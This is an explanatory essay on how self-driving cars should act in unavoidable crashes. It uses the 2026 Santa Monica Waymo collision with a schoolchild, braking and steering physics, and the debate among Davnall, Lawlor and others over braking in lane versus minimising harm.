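# How self-driving cars should behave in unavoidable crashes, and whether predictable failure matters to the public

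## What are unavoidable crashes and predictable failures?

A self-driving car is one whose automated system does all the driving, at least in some conditions, without a human ready to take over immediately. Like any car, it needs room to stop and occasionally does not have enough. How it behaves then depends largely on decisions its makers made long before. A human driver would mostly be reacting, but the makers have time to think, so other people can ask what they should have decided.

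A crash in Santa Monica, California, is a mild example of the problem. On the morning of 23 January 2026, an empty Waymo robotaxi was travelling at 17 mph near an elementary school. A nine-year-old girl got out of the last of five cars queuing in the opposite lane and ran across the road between it and a large SUV. The robotaxi braked but hit her near its right front headlight. She fell, got up and walked to the kerb with minor injuries. These details come from NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), a preliminary report by the US agency that investigates transport accidents, which had not yet determined a probable cause. Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) put the speed at impact below 6 mph and estimated, using the company's own model, that a fully attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph.

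The girl came into view inside the car's stopping distance, which is the distance a car travels between detecting a hazard and stopping. Braking could make the impact less severe but could not prevent it.

### How the car drives

A self-driving car's computers sense, predict, plan and act many times a second. Waymo's cars sense with cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance by bouncing laser light off objects. Software locates each pedestrian, car and traffic cone in three dimensions by matching the lidar measurements to the camera images. It then predicts what other road users will do over the next few seconds and plans a trajectory, which is the car's path and its speeds along that path. According to Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025), a neural network generates this trajectory and a separate onboard validation layer checks it. The car then steers, brakes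 and accelerates to follow the trajectory.

Waymo splits perception between a fast component that locates objects and a slow one that interprets whole scenes. Dmitri Dolgov, Waymo's co-chief executive, explained the purpose of the fast component in Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think*. He described a case very like the one in Santa Monica, in which an object appears from behind a parked car and "milliseconds really matter". Waymo's example for the slow component is a burning vehicle beside a physically clear lane, where the sensible thing is to turn round. Recognising that a school drop-off calls for extra care would seem to be a job for the slow component.

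A self-driving car has to act on incomplete information, because its sensors have limited range, other vehicles block their view, and the scene changes slightly while the computer processes it. Roff (2018), in *The folly of trolleys*, describes the car's task with a standard model from robotics, the partially observable Markov decision process. In this model, the world is in one of many possible states, and the car cannot directly observe which one. It works instead from a belief, which assigns a probability to each state, perhaps a 1% chance that someone is standing behind an SUV and a 99% chance that nobody is. A rule called a policy maps each belief to an action. After each action, the car uses new measurements to update its belief, then applies the policy again. Waymo's current cars rely on trained neural networks, and nobody needs to write out such a model in full, but it still describes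 the problem well. The car makes a long series of small choices under this uncertainty, most of them before anything has gone wrong.

### Which cars count

Engineers classify vehicle automation on a six-level scale from SAE International, a standards body. The definitions below are adapted from those shown to drivers in the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's *Trends in U.S. Drivers’ Perceptions and Attitudes Toward Vehicle Automation, 2019–2025* (2026), with examples added.

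| Level | What the car does | What the human does | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Warns, or helps for a moment | Drives | Automatic emergency braking |
| 1 | Steers or controls speed | Drives | Adaptive cruise control |
| 2 | Steers and controls speed | Stays in control at all times | Tesla Autopilot, GM Super Cruise, Ford BlueCruise |
| 3 | Drives, in some conditions | Takes over when the car prompts | Traffic jam chauffeur |
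| 4 | Drives, in some conditions | Need not pay attention | Waymo robotaxi |
| 5 | Drives anywhere, at any time | Need not pay attention | None yet |

The important division is between Levels 2 and 3. SAE International's one-page chart, *SAE J3016 Levels of Driving Automation* (2021), uses the words "You are driving" up to Level 2, even when your feet are off the pedals, and "You are not driving" from Level 3. Cars up to Level 2 are driver-assistance cars, which need a supervising driver. From Level 3, avoiding crashes is part of the automated system's job under SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021). Level 3 is an awkward case because a human must still be available. The Santa Monica car was Level 4. A remote assistance agent in Michigan called the emergency services and later gave the car directions to the kerb, but those directions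 were advice, and the agent was not driving the car.

Public debate confuses cars that need a driver's supervision with cars that drive themselves, and brand names add to the confusion. In the United States, Tesla calls its driver-assistance system Full Self-Driving (Supervised). In Europe, it changed the name to Tesla Assisted Driving after Germany called the old one misleading (Lambert, 2026, *Tesla drops 'Full Self-Driving' name in Europe after Germany pushback*). Yet Tesla's robotaxis in Austin appear to have started running without supervision (Bonk, 2026, *Tesla's Robotaxi fleet might finally be driving around Austin unsupervised*). Tesla was aiming to bring unsupervised driving to customers' own cars in the second quarter of 2027, and only inside its robotaxi zones (Lambert, 2026, *Tesla pushes unsupervised FSD to Q2 2027, and only inside Robotaxi zones*). In an April 2026 survey of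 2,898 American vehicle owners, only 58% correctly identified full automation, up from 43% in 2024 (JD Power, 2026, *Confidence in Self-Driving Vehicles Remains Stalled*). Some of the other 42% presumably think of a supervised Tesla when a pollster asks them about self-driving cars.

### Unavoidable from when?

A crash is unavoidable when every manoeuvre still open to the car ends in a collision or in leaving the road. Whether a crash fits this definition depends on which moment one considers.

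Suppose a child steps out 15 feet ahead of a car whose brakes act after 0.3 seconds and then slow it at 0.7 times the acceleration of gravity, which is firm braking on a dry road. At 17 mph, the car needs about 21 feet to stop, so it hits the child at roughly 11 mph. At 10 mph, it needs about 9 feet and stops in time. Once the child is visible, the faster car can't avoid the collision by braking, and if there are obstacles on both sides, the crash is unavoidable. Five seconds earlier, that car was about 125 feet farther back on an open road, and slowing to 10 mph would have prevented the crash.

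In *Is a Robotaxi Crash Really "Unavoidable"?*, Philip Koopman, an engineer who has worked on self-driving safety for about thirty years, makes this point against the companies. He objects that Waymo's comparison with an attentive human begins when the child comes into view, so it leaves out the speed a careful driver would have chosen before that, with children about and cars double-parked. He has the same complaint about a collision six days earlier, in which a robotaxi from another company, Zoox, struck the opening door of a parked car. Zoox called the contact unavoidable, but Koopman argues that a careful driver who had just watched somebody park might have slowed down or moved over. He also pointed out, in Axios' *Robot vs. human* (2026), that young drivers have quicker reflexes than old ones but much worse safety records.

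The argument is right in general, but how far it applies to Santa Monica is less clear. Koopman contrasts the careful human with a robot that drives obliviously at the posted limit, but the Jaguar was doing 17 mph where the limit was 25. However, a 15 mph zone had ended only about 40 feet before the impact, which a car at 17 mph covers in 1.6 seconds. The NTSB's account doesn't include the car's speed in that zone. NHTSA, the federal road-safety regulator, opened its own investigation with *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026) to find out whether the car "exercised appropriate caution" near a school at drop-off time and whether it kept to the posted limits.

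Some unavoidable crashes involve no choice between people. In Santa Monica, the girl was the only person in the car's way, and the obvious response was to brake hard. A dilemma case is an unavoidable crash in which different manoeuvres would harm different people, such as when the car can avoid a child in the road only by swerving into a cyclist. Philosophers often model these cases on the trolley problem, a thought experiment in which a bystander can divert a runaway trolley from a track with five workers on it to a track with one.

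Roff thinks the thought experiment is a misleading model for self-driving cars. The bystander makes one choice with a known outcome, while a car makes a sequence of choices based only on probabilities. She also quotes the philosopher Patrick Lin, who defends the thought experiment. He accepts that unavoidable crashes are rare, but holds that it isolates assumptions worth testing, such as whether the number of victims matters. He adds that programmers "do have the time to get it right" and so bear more responsibility for bad outcomes. The two positions are compatible, because Roff's point is mainly about how the car works and doesn't relieve the people who set its priorities of responsibility.

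### Counting harm and counting crashes

A car that crept past every stopped vehicle at walking pace would hurt hardly anyone and would be of little use as transport. Makers therefore need some way to weigh unlikely harms against other things, and the usual tool is expected harm: the harm of each possible outcome multiplied by its probability, added up. For a manoeuvre *a*,

expected harm(*a*) = Σ probability(outcome, given *a*) × harm(outcome).

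Suppose harm is scored from 0 (no injury) to 100 (death). If the car brakes in its lane, there is a 90% chance of a slow collision with a pedestrian, with a harm of 10, so the expected harm is 0.9 × 10 = 9. If it swerves, there is a 20% chance of hitting a cyclist (harm 50) and a 10% chance of hitting a wall and hurting the passenger (harm 20), so the expected harm is 0.2 × 50 + 0.1 × 20 = 12. Braking has the lower expected harm, even though swerving offers a 70% chance that nobody gets hurt and braking only 10%. The result also depends on the harm scores, which sensors can't supply. If the cyclist's injury were scored at 30, the expected harm of swerving would fall to 8, making it the better choice. Roff makes the same point about learning systems, arguing that somebody has to specify what counts as a good outcome before a machine can optimise for it.

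The aggregate crash rate is the number of crashes, injuries or deaths per mile across a fleet, whatever their kind, whereas expected harm applies to a single decision. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) calculated this rate for Waymo's driverless cars from 2021 to 2024, excluding freeways. They read each incident report and counted only the crashes that a reasonable person would, or might, have reported to the police. They found 64 in about 50 million miles, or 1.28 per million miles. Human drivers in the same areas had 4.06 police-reported crashes per million miles, so Waymo's rate was 68% lower. The human figure includes drunk and distracted drivers, so it measures how people actually drive rather than how well they could.

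A single crash rate also combines very different events, so a child struck outside a school counts the same as a crumpled bumper at a traffic light. Waymo's cars ran into the back of another vehicle 91% less often than human drivers did. Their rate of collisions with cyclists was 1.19 times the human rate, but that estimate is based on three crashes, and the plausible range is 0.38 to 3.69 times.

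### Three meanings of "predictable"

People who ask for predictable self-driving cars may want any of three things. *Specified behaviour* means the maker can state in advance what the car will do in a given situation. *Readable behaviour* means people nearby can tell in the moment what the car will do next. *Understandable failure* means the car errs in situations where the public expects errors and can see why they happen.

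A car can have one of these properties without another. Suppose a car brakes hard for every dark shadow across the road. Its behaviour is completely specified, because its engineers could write a one-line rule that predicts it every time. The driver behind sees an empty sunlit street and would not expect the braking, at least until she had followed the car past a few trees. If she hits it, people who hear about the crash will struggle to see why a car would stop for a shadow, because human drivers hardly ever do. Engineers call this error a false positive, the detection of a hazard that is not there. A false negative is the failure to detect a real hazard.

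A car driven by a trained neural network can show the opposite combination. It may slow early and stop gently well short of a crossing, so that a pedestrian on the far pavement can tell what it is doing, even though no engineer could have predicted exactly where it would stop. A validation layer like Waymo's specifies the car's behavior in part by ruling out certain paths, but engineers still can't predict which of the acceptable paths the car will take.

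The Santa Monica crash was an understandable failure, since most people can picture a driver hitting a child who runs out between stopped cars. But being easy to understand does not excuse a failure. Koopman complains that children run out at school drop-off all the time and that careful drivers allow for it.

Other failure modes, meaning particular ways a system goes wrong, are stranger. On 20 April 2026 an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of a 40 mph road. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected water that might be impassable but drove on at reduced speed. People drive into floods too, but often because they misjudge the depth. In July Waymo reported a defect that could send its cars into freeway construction zones at speed. One cause it gave, in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), was that the software wrongly prioritized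 avoiding other freeway hazards. An engineer can understand that explanation after examining the logs, but a road worker watching the car come through the cones has no way to tell why it is happening, and would not have expected the mistake from any sober driver.

The first question is what a self-driving car should do when it can no longer avoid a crash, and in the seconds before that. The second is whether people care about how these cars fail, apart from how often they fail. If they do, a company could halve its crash rate again without making the public more comfortable with its cars.

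## What can a car still do when it cannot avoid a crash?

Tyre grip sets most of the limits on what a car can do in the last second before a crash. A car speeds up, slows down and turns by pushing against the road through four patches of rubber, each roughly the size of a hand. Better sensors and software let the car start a manoeuvre earlier or control it more finely, but they can't give the tyres more grip.

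### Braking

The greatest force the tyres can exert is the car's weight multiplied by μ, the coefficient of friction between rubber and road. On dry asphalt μ is about 0.8, and on a slippery wet road it may be half that. Weight is mass times *g*, the acceleration of gravity (9.81 m/s²), so a car of mass *m* can brake with a force of at most μ*mg*. Over a distance *d*, that force removes an amount of energy equal to μ*mgd*. The car's kinetic energy at speed *v* is ½*mv*², and the car stops when the brakes have removed all of it. If we set the two equal, the mass cancels out and the braking distance is

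*d* = *v*²/(2μ*g*).

If its brakes act immediately and the friction coefficient μ between tyres and road is 0.8, a car at 50 km/h (13.9 m/s) needs 13.9²/(2 × 0.8 × 9.81), or about 12 m, to stop. At 100 km/h it needs 49 m, four times as far.

Now suppose a person is standing 10 m ahead of the car doing 50 km/h. It will hit her at whatever speed remains after 10 m of braking:

impact speed = √(*v*² − 2μ*g* × 10) = √(193 − 157) = 6 m/s, or about 22 km/h.

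The car has used more than four-fifths of its braking distance and still has over two-fifths of its initial speed. Braking removes the same energy in every metre, so the speed falls slowly at first and quickly at the end. The last few metres of braking therefore greatly reduce the impact speed, and braking early makes room for them. If the brakes take 0.3 seconds to act, the car covers 4 m before it begins to slow and hits the person at 36 km/h instead of 22 km/h.

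### Steering

A car that can't stop in time may still be able to steer around the obstacle. If it uses all its grip to steer, it accelerates sideways at μ*g*, where μ is the friction coefficient, and moves ½μ*gt*² sideways in time *t*. With μ = 0.8, moving 2 m, a little more than the width of most cars, takes √(2 × 2/(0.8 × 9.81)) = 0.71 seconds at any speed. In that time a car travels about 10 m at 50 km/h and about 20 m at 100 km/h.

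The distance needed for this sidestep grows in proportion to speed, while the braking distance grows with the square of the speed. Stopping takes less room than sidestepping up to about 40 km/h, and more at higher speeds.

| Speed | Stopping | Moving 2 m aside | Moving 2 m aside and straightening up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 km/h | 4.4 m | 5.9 m | 8.4 m |
| 40 km/h | 7.9 m | 7.9 m | 11.2 m |
| 50 km/h | 12.3 m | 9.9 m | 14.0 m |
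| 70 km/h | 24.1 m | 13.9 m | 19.6 m |
| 100 km/h | 49.2 m | 19.8 m | 28.0 m |

The last column is there because a car must also straighten out after a sidestep. At 50 km/h, a car that has just moved 2 m aside is pointing about 23 degrees away from its lane and drifting sideways at about 20 km/h. To cancel the drift, it has to steer back equally hard for equally long, which carries it another 2 m across. It ends up 4 m from where it started, more than the width of a typical lane. If there are only 2 m to spare, the car must start steering back halfway through, and the whole manoeuvre takes about 40% more road than the sidestep alone. Steering then needs less road than braking only above about 57 km/h.

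A car can also brake and steer together, but both use the same grip. The two forces act at right angles, so they combine like the short sides of a right-angled triangle whose long side is the total grip. A car using 80% of its grip for braking has √(1 − 0.8²) = 0.6, or 60%, left for steering, so the first fifth of braking it gives up frees three-fifths of its steering. At 50 km/h, a car splitting its grip this way needs between 10 and 11 m to move 2 m aside, hardly more than if it used all its grip for steering, and it slows to about 30 km/h on the way.

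All of these are best cases. The front wheels take time to turn, and the tyres and suspension take a moment longer to build up sideways force. At 50 km/h, the car travels 1.4 m every tenth of a second. The car also has to estimate μ. If its estimate is too high, a car braking in a straight line travels farther than planned, though anti-lock brakes keep its wheels turning, while a car swerving at its limit may slide or spin. When μ is 0.4, the speed above which steering needs less room than braking falls to about 28 km/h, so swerving appears better than braking over a wider range of speeds on slippery roads, where the car is most likely to lose control.

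### Davnall's case for braking in a straight line

*Solving the Single-Vehicle Self-Driving Car Trolley Problem* (Davnall, 2019) argues from this physics that a self-driving car in an unavoidable crash should always do its best emergency stop and never swerve. Davnall thinks the philosophical debate over whom the car should hit is mistaken, because the two options are never evenly matched. Engineers had already made the point in passing, and she quotes Andrew Chatham, who worked on Google's self-driving car project, as saying in 2016 that the answer is "almost always 'slam on the brakes'".

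She limits the claim to crashes where the car has working brakes and rubber tyres, is on an ordinary road, and will hit something whether it brakes or swerves. No other vehicle is involved.

She argues that the danger in these cases comes from the car's own momentum, so the surest way to reduce the harm is to lose speed as fast as possible by braking in a straight line. Small differences in speed matter in town. She cites a study by Erik Rosén and Ulrich Sander in which a pedestrian hit at 50 km/h was more than twice as likely to die as one hit at 40 km/h, and more than five times as likely as one hit at 30 km/h.

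The second step is that a car that swerves may lose control. A rolling tyre grips the road better than a sliding one, so a car suddenly loses grip when its tyres start to slide. A car that swerves hard enough to miss something inside its stopping distance is close to that point. If it spins, it may hit something sideways and lose the benefit of its front, which carmakers design so that the bonnet lifts a pedestrian and the crumple zone protects the people inside. Davnall cites figures from D. C. Richards for the driver's risk of death. In a crash that changes the car's speed by 30 mph, the risk is 3% if the impact is frontal and 25% if something strikes the car's side. At 40 mph, the risks are 17% and 85%.

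Finally, a car would need a great deal of information to justify these risks. It would have to determine whether the grip is even along the whole path of the swerve, how high the kerb is, whether the grass hides a ditch, and whether anyone is standing behind the people it can detect. It would also have to predict what those people will do. Children who have run into the road may jump back towards the pavement, into the path of a swerving car. Davnall argues that a car braking in its own lane is the easiest for them to predict and react to, so the case for braking rests on predictability as well as tyre grip.

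Bends pose a problem because a car that brakes in a straight line will leave its lane. She replies that cars take tight bends slowly, so they need less room to stop and have more grip left for following the curve. She adds that a careful self-driving car can slow down further wherever the lane is narrow.

The table above shows that at 50 km/h a car can steer around a person in less room than it needs to stop, but in her dilemma the space to the side is occupied too. Suppose a pedestrian is 11 m ahead of the car, with a cyclist alongside the pedestrian. If the car brakes in a straight line, it hits the pedestrian at 16 km/h. With the 80–60 mixture of braking and steering, it just misses the pedestrian and hits the cyclist at about 30 km/h, with more than three times the energy of the 16 km/h impact. If it steers without braking, it hits the cyclist at about 50 km/h. Even a perfectly executed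 swerve reduces braking, so when both paths end in a collision, the car hits harder if it swerves. If the road beside the pedestrian is clear, the car can avoid the crash and there is no dilemma.

Davnall goes further. She imagines an empty car on a straight road with flat verges, where the only person around steps out in front of it. Even here she would have the car brake and hit the person, because it can't be sure that the verge is smooth or that the tyres will keep their grip. The answer depends on how well the car can judge the next 20 m of ground, as well as on the physics. Her doubts are reasonable for a grass verge, but much less so for a neighbouring lane that has the same asphalt and that lidar can show to be empty.

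Davnall's rule looks weakest at motorway speeds. She writes that if the car would still hit something at over 50 mph after the best possible braking, any swerve sharp enough to miss it would be "absurdly risky". A car travelling at 130 km/h that brakes fully for a fallen crate 50 m ahead would still hit it at 82 km/h, or 51 mph. Moving 2 m aside and straightening up within those 50 m would be a brisk lane change, using just over half the available grip. If the lane is clear, that seems better than hitting the crate. Davnall's argument is strong for the dilemma she defines, but it doesn't justify a general ban on steering.

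### The Santa Monica collision

The Waymo car that hit the nine-year-old girl in Santa Monica did what Davnall recommends. Waymo reported the crash under a US order, described in NHTSA's *Incident Reporting for Automated Driving Systems*, that requires companies to report certain crashes involving automated cars. According to the report, reproduced in Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report* (2026), the car was "proceeding straight", braked hard and made contact at 6 mph. Steering would have helped little, because the girl was running from the car's left to its right and had crossed most of its width when the right headlight reached her. Swerving right would have turned the car in the direction she was running, and swerving left would have sent it towards the line of waiting vehicles.

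Waymo compared that 6 mph with the 14 mph at which, according to its model, an attentive human would have hit her. If both brake with a friction coefficient of 0.8, slowing from 17 to 6 mph takes 3.2 m and slowing from 17 to 14 mph takes 1.2 m. A car at 17 mph covers the 2 m difference in a little over a quarter of a second. So if Waymo is right, its car began braking about a quarter of a second before an attentive person would have. That is a believable advantage for a computer, but Waymo's statement doesn't give the response time or braking force it assumed for the human.

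Waymo had been working on such comparisons for some years. Its paper *Benchmarking AV safety* (2022) introduced a method for modelling how quickly an attentive driver responds when a crash is imminent. The model driver, called NIEON, is never impaired and always has its eyes on the conflict. That is a high standard, since no human drives like that all the time, but it is low in one respect because the model driver starts with the robotaxi's own speed and position.

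The reported speeds support Koopman's objection that such a comparison leaves out earlier caution. Braking distance depends on the square of speed, so slowing from 17 to 6 mph takes the same distance as stopping from just under 16 mph (17² − 6² = 253, and 16² = 256). The car's quick reaction made the collision less severe, but driving 2 mph slower, at 15 mph, when the girl appeared in the same place would probably have prevented it. A human who reacted a quarter of a second later would have needed to be driving at about 13 mph to stop in time. These estimates assume steady braking and ignore the girl's own movement.

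Waymo has since replaced the model. According to *Waymo says it built a better benchmark for comparing robotaxis to humans* (2026), the new version represents how "a careful and competent human driver responds to traffic conflicts". Koopman's objection still applies unless the new model also includes slowing down before any conflict arises.

When NHTSA opened its investigation five days after the crash, it wrote that the girl had run out from behind a double-parked SUV. But NTSB investigators later found, from the school's surveillance video and the car's own cameras, that the SUV was in an ordinary queue at a stop sign. They also found that the robotaxi had just dropped off a passenger at the stop sign in front of the school before turning into the street where it hit her. The robotaxi's location and the time of day were enough to identify a school drop-off, regardless of what its cameras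 could see.

It is still unclear whether the car broke a speed limit. Santa Monica Next's *NTSB Offers Initial Assessment of Waymo Crash Near Grant Elementary* argues that it was probably speeding moments earlier, because the 15 mph zone had ended only 40 feet before the impact. But the car could have kept to the limit. Allowing for the distance it used to react and brake, it had perhaps 7 m to go from 15 to 17 mph, which takes an acceleration of about a tenth of gravity, as is normal for drivers leaving a slow zone. Even so, it would have been speeding up alongside a queue of parents dropping off their children, which is unlikely to reassure Koopman.

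Other evidence suggests that the girl contributed to the collision. Police told the Santa Monica Daily Press that, according to preliminary information, she had crossed outside an available crosswalk and away from an on-duty crossing guard (*Federal safety board releases preliminary findings in Waymo-student collision near elementary school*). This may affect legal fault, but it matters less for how the car should have driven, since school speed limits exist in large part because children cross in the wrong place.

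NHTSA's investigation covers about 3,067 cars with the same generation of Waymo's system. It includes how they are meant to behave near schools and what this car did after the impact. In mid-2026, NTSB's *Automated Driving Systems Investigations* still listed the agency's investigation of the crash as ongoing. The crash was the second time a Waymo car had made contact with a child, according to federal records cited in KQED's *Waymo Under Federal Investigation After Robotaxi Strikes Child Outside Elementary School*.

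### When other vehicles are moving too

Davnall's argument depends on the car's own momentum being the main danger, but in several of the more serious crashes that Waymo reported in 2026, most of the danger came from another road user's momentum.

One night in September, a Waymo car was driving in the right-hand lane of a Los Angeles street when an SUV sped through an intersection, crossed three lanes of traffic and headed towards it on the wrong side of the road. The Waymo car began to slow, but the SUV hit it head-on and pushed it backwards into a streetlight. The SUV's driver went to hospital with alleged serious injuries. This account comes from Waymo's federal report, reproduced by The Machine Record, a public register of incidents involving robots.

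Sven Nyholm and Jilles Smids had imagined a very similar case, in which a truck leaves its lane and comes straight at a self-driving car. Davnall, who discusses their case, admits that braking does little about the energy of a heavy oncoming vehicle and that mounting the kerb might sometimes be safer. She still favours braking first, because it gives the other driver more time to correct and lets the car turn more sharply if necessary. In Los Angeles, slowing down did not prevent the crash. The report doesn't give either vehicle's speed, the distance at which the SUV's path became clear, or what was beside the road, so it can't show whether steering would have worked better. A driver who has just crossed three lanes may also swerve back, which makes it hard to know which way to steer.

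Davnall concedes that hard braking directly increases one risk, that a tailgater will run into the back of the car. Davnall expects such crashes to be fairly mild, because both vehicles are doing about the same speed when the braking starts. In August, a driver in Denver hit a Waymo car from behind while it was yielding to a pedestrian, and police cited the driver for following too closely (Metzger, 2026, *Self-driving Waymo involved in crash in Denver, police say not at fault*).

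That reasoning doesn't cover a car that has already stopped. In September a car ran into the back of a Waymo waiting at a red light in Atlanta, and a passenger in the Waymo reported a moderate injury, according to The Machine Record's *A Waymo autonomous vehicle (Jaguar I-Pace) was involved in a crash*. The robotaxi could do nothing useful. Davnall describes a hard case between these two, in which a tarpaulin blows into the road while a large truck follows close behind. Gentle braking would have the better outcome, since hitting a tarpaulin does little harm, but she hesitates to allow it as a general policy because the car would first have to be sure that the object was a tarpaulin.

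A car that leaves its lane after hitting someone can cause a second crash, as a human driver's did in Los Angeles in July. The car hit a pedestrian who was pushing a cart across Venice Boulevard, then crossed the double yellow lines and struck an oncoming Waymo. The pedestrian was seriously injured, and both of the Waymo's riders reported injuries, one of them moderate, according to the federal report summarised in The Machine Record's *A car that had struck a pedestrian on Venice Boulevard*. ABC7 San Francisco's *Woman critically injured in 2-car crash involving Waymo vehicle in Southern California* (2026) quotes Waymo describing the car as "swerving", but it is unclear whether the driver steered across the lines deliberately or lost control.

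Sometimes a car has almost no time for either manoeuvre. In Dallas in August, a vehicle hit a man crossing Maple Avenue late at night and pushed him into a Waymo travelling in the opposite direction. FOX 4's *Pedestrian struck by 2 vehicles, including Waymo* reported that he died in hospital. Alvarez (2026) reports in *Waymo involved in a fatal accident in Dallas (not at fault)* that the robotaxi was empty and had slowed before the contact.

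### How often does a car choose whom to hit?

None of these accounts describes a self-driving car choosing between victims. They cover only a handful of the crashes on record. Platform Aeronaut's *SGO Crash Reports* lists 2,686 federal reports from 11 manufacturers that match vehicles in the robotaxi fleets it tracks. It is fair to guess that dilemma cases are rare among them, but nobody seems to have published a count, so there is no basis for giving a percentage.

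The reports are also poorly suited to such a count because they don't list the manoeuvres that were still open to the car. The companies that write them record the car's speed and direction, who was hurt and whether the airbags went off. If a car braked towards one person because a swerve would have hit another, the report could read exactly like the one from Santa Monica. Finding out whether a car had faced such a choice would require the company's logs, and perhaps a reconstruction of the paths that the car's planning software rejected.

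Of these crashes, the one in Denver comes closest to involving a choice. By yielding, the car protected a pedestrian in front of it but exposed itself and the driver behind to a collision. Drivers make the same tradeoff whenever they brake for someone with another car close behind, and they rarely think of it as choosing a victim.

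## Should the car stay in its lane or aim for the least harm?

Davnall's argument from tyre grip does not settle some dilemma cases. Occasionally, a self-driving car will have enough grip and a good enough view to swerve under control. It may correctly predict that swerving will lead to fewer deaths, even though it will hit somebody who was in no danger. Philosophers, engineers and lawmakers disagree about whether the car should swerve in such cases.

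### Minimising expected harm

One answer is that the car should take whichever manoeuvre has the lowest expected harm, no matter who suffers it. Suppose a fleet of cars meets 1,000 emergencies in which braking in the lane would kill two people and swerving would kill one other person. Always staying in the lane would kill 2,000 people and always swerving would kill 1,000, so a company whose cars always stayed in their lane would have to explain the 1,000 extra deaths. Someone who is equally likely to be any of the three people in an emergency has a two in three chance of dying if the car stays in its lane and a one in three chance if it swerves, so she should want it to swerve even if she cares only about herself.

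*Exceptional Driving Principles for Autonomous Vehicles* (D'Amato, Dancel et al., 2022) repeats Patrick Lin's well-known objection to aiming for the least harm. Suppose a car must hit one of two cyclists, and the crash would kill a cyclist with a helmet 20% of the time and a cyclist without one 30% of the time. A car aiming for the least harm would hit the cyclist with the helmet. This penalises the cyclist who took more care, and gives anyone who understands the policy a reason not to wear a helmet.

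A defender of minimising harm can reply that the calculation should include this effect. If a policy makes people give up helmets, it does not minimise harm in the long run, so the car should ignore helmets. But the manufacturer then has to predict how millions of people will respond to its policy, as well as how each crash will turn out. D'Amato and colleagues doubted in 2022 that any car could accurately predict even the outcome of a collision several seconds ahead. A rough estimate may still be enough to tell a crash with five victims from a crash with one, but it is a poor reason to swerve into someone because her chance of survival looks ten percentage points higher than another person's.

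### Lawlor's safe spaces

Rob Lawlor, an ethicist at the University of Leeds, rejects harm minimisation for self-driving cars. In *The Ethics of Automated Vehicles* (2021), he argues that a car should not swerve to avoid people in its path if doing so puts others at risk, even if we assume that the bystander in the trolley problem may divert the trolley. The car should swerve if that would endanger nobody.

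His main case is called Follow the Leader. Seven adults are waiting to cross a British road, where cars drive on the left. One of them sees a car coming, judges correctly that she has time to get clear of its lane, and runs. Five friends run after her but start too late. The seventh decides it looks unsafe and stays on the pavement. The car can't stop in time. It can brake in its lane and hit the five, swerve right into the opposite lane, which has no traffic, and hit the first runner, or swerve left onto the pavement and hit the person who waited.

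Either swerve would hit one person, so the number of casualties gives no reason to prefer one to the other. Lawlor expects nearly everyone to find swerving onto the pavement much worse. Nobody would feel such a difference between two trolley side tracks with one person on each. He concludes that the pavement matters because drivers are supposed to stay off it and people rely on that.

Lawlor thinks the car should not mount the pavement even if the person there was no more careful than the people in the road. In the case called Freak Wind, a violent gust blows two pedestrians into the road in front of a car, while a third just manages to stay on the pavement. There is oncoming traffic in the other lane. The two in the road have done nothing wrong, but Lawlor would still not have the car swerve onto the pavement to save them. He adds that a computer is unlikely to be able to tell whether someone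 stepped into the road, lost her balance or was pushed.

In Pillion Passenger, a car and a cyclist are approaching a junction side by side at 30 mph. Their light has turned green, but a motorcyclist with a passenger jumps the red light and crosses in front of them. If the car brakes in its lane, it hits the back of the motorcycle. If it swerves left, it misses the motorcycle and hits the cyclist. Swerving right would still hit the motorcycle and would take the car into oncoming traffic. The passenger is as blameless as the cyclist, and there are two people on the motorcycle. Lawlor's answer depends on who was responsible for preventing each harm. Keeping the passenger safe was mainly the motorcyclist's job, while the car's maker has to ensure that the car does not drive into a cyclist who is where she should be.

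Lawlor draws the idea of a safe space from these cases. Pavements, pedestrian crossings and traffic islands are the obvious examples, but he extends the idea to anyone who is not "somewhere they should not be". The first runner in Follow the Leader is in a safe space because she had reached a lane with no traffic in it. So is a passenger in a car that is driving lawfully. Safe spaces limit what a car may do to reduce casualties, but they don't oblige it to protect everyone inside them. A self-driving car with a passenger on board need not speed up to block another vehicle that is veering towards people on the pavement.

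One objection is that this rule lets more people die, and that each of us would be safer if cars saved the greater number. Lawlor replies that saving the greater number makes people safer only on average. A careful pedestrian may be safer if cars never swerve into her, because other people's recklessness can't then redirect a car towards her. If the five friends in Follow the Leader know that cars will swerve, their mistake kills the woman who judged the gap correctly. He also suggests that people will take more care if their safety depends on their own behaviour, which might even reduce deaths overall. He offers no data for this and doesn't rely on it. His main reply is a moral one. Most people think a surgeon must not kill one healthy patient to give his organs to five others, even though doing so would save more lives.

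Lawlor would have the car stay in its lane even when swerving would cause far fewer expected deaths. He adapts Nyholm and Smids's case of the oncoming truck, with five people in the self-driving car. If the car stays in its lane, there is a 90% chance of a collision, which would give each passenger a 40% chance of dying. If it swerves, there is a 10% chance that it hits a pedestrian on the pavement, who would then have a 10% chance of dying. Staying in the lane causes 5 × 0.9 × 0.4 = 1.8 expected deaths, and swerving causes 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, which is 180 times fewer. Lawlor compares the swerve to saving five people by performing a medical procedure on a healthy man without his consent, with a 1% chance of killing him.

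The comparison with doctors seems weaker than Lawlor thinks. Doctors need a patient's consent for even a tiny risk, but every passing car imposes a small risk on pedestrians who never agreed to it. The size of the risk must therefore be what rules out the swerve. Lawlor allows a car to impose a negligible risk and says that 1% is far above that level, but he declines to say where the level is, which an engineer would need to know.

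His wider definition of a safe space has a similar problem. He sets blame aside because cars can't judge it, but a car would also struggle to judge whether someone is where they should be. Even a human with time to think could find the first runner's case debatable. A computer could apply a simpler version of the rule that protects everyone outside the car's current path.

### The dispute over the trolley problem

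Nyholm and Smids, whose truck example Lawlor uses, think that trolley cases are a poor guide to programming cars. Like Roff, they object that trolley cases specify how each choice will turn out, while the outcomes in a real crash are uncertain. The bystander in a trolley case must also decide alone and at once, using only the few facts the case allows, whereas the makers, regulators and others who decide how a car will behave can take their time and consider anything they find relevant. Trolley cases also leave out moral and legal responsibility, which someone has to bear when a company's car kills a pedestrian.

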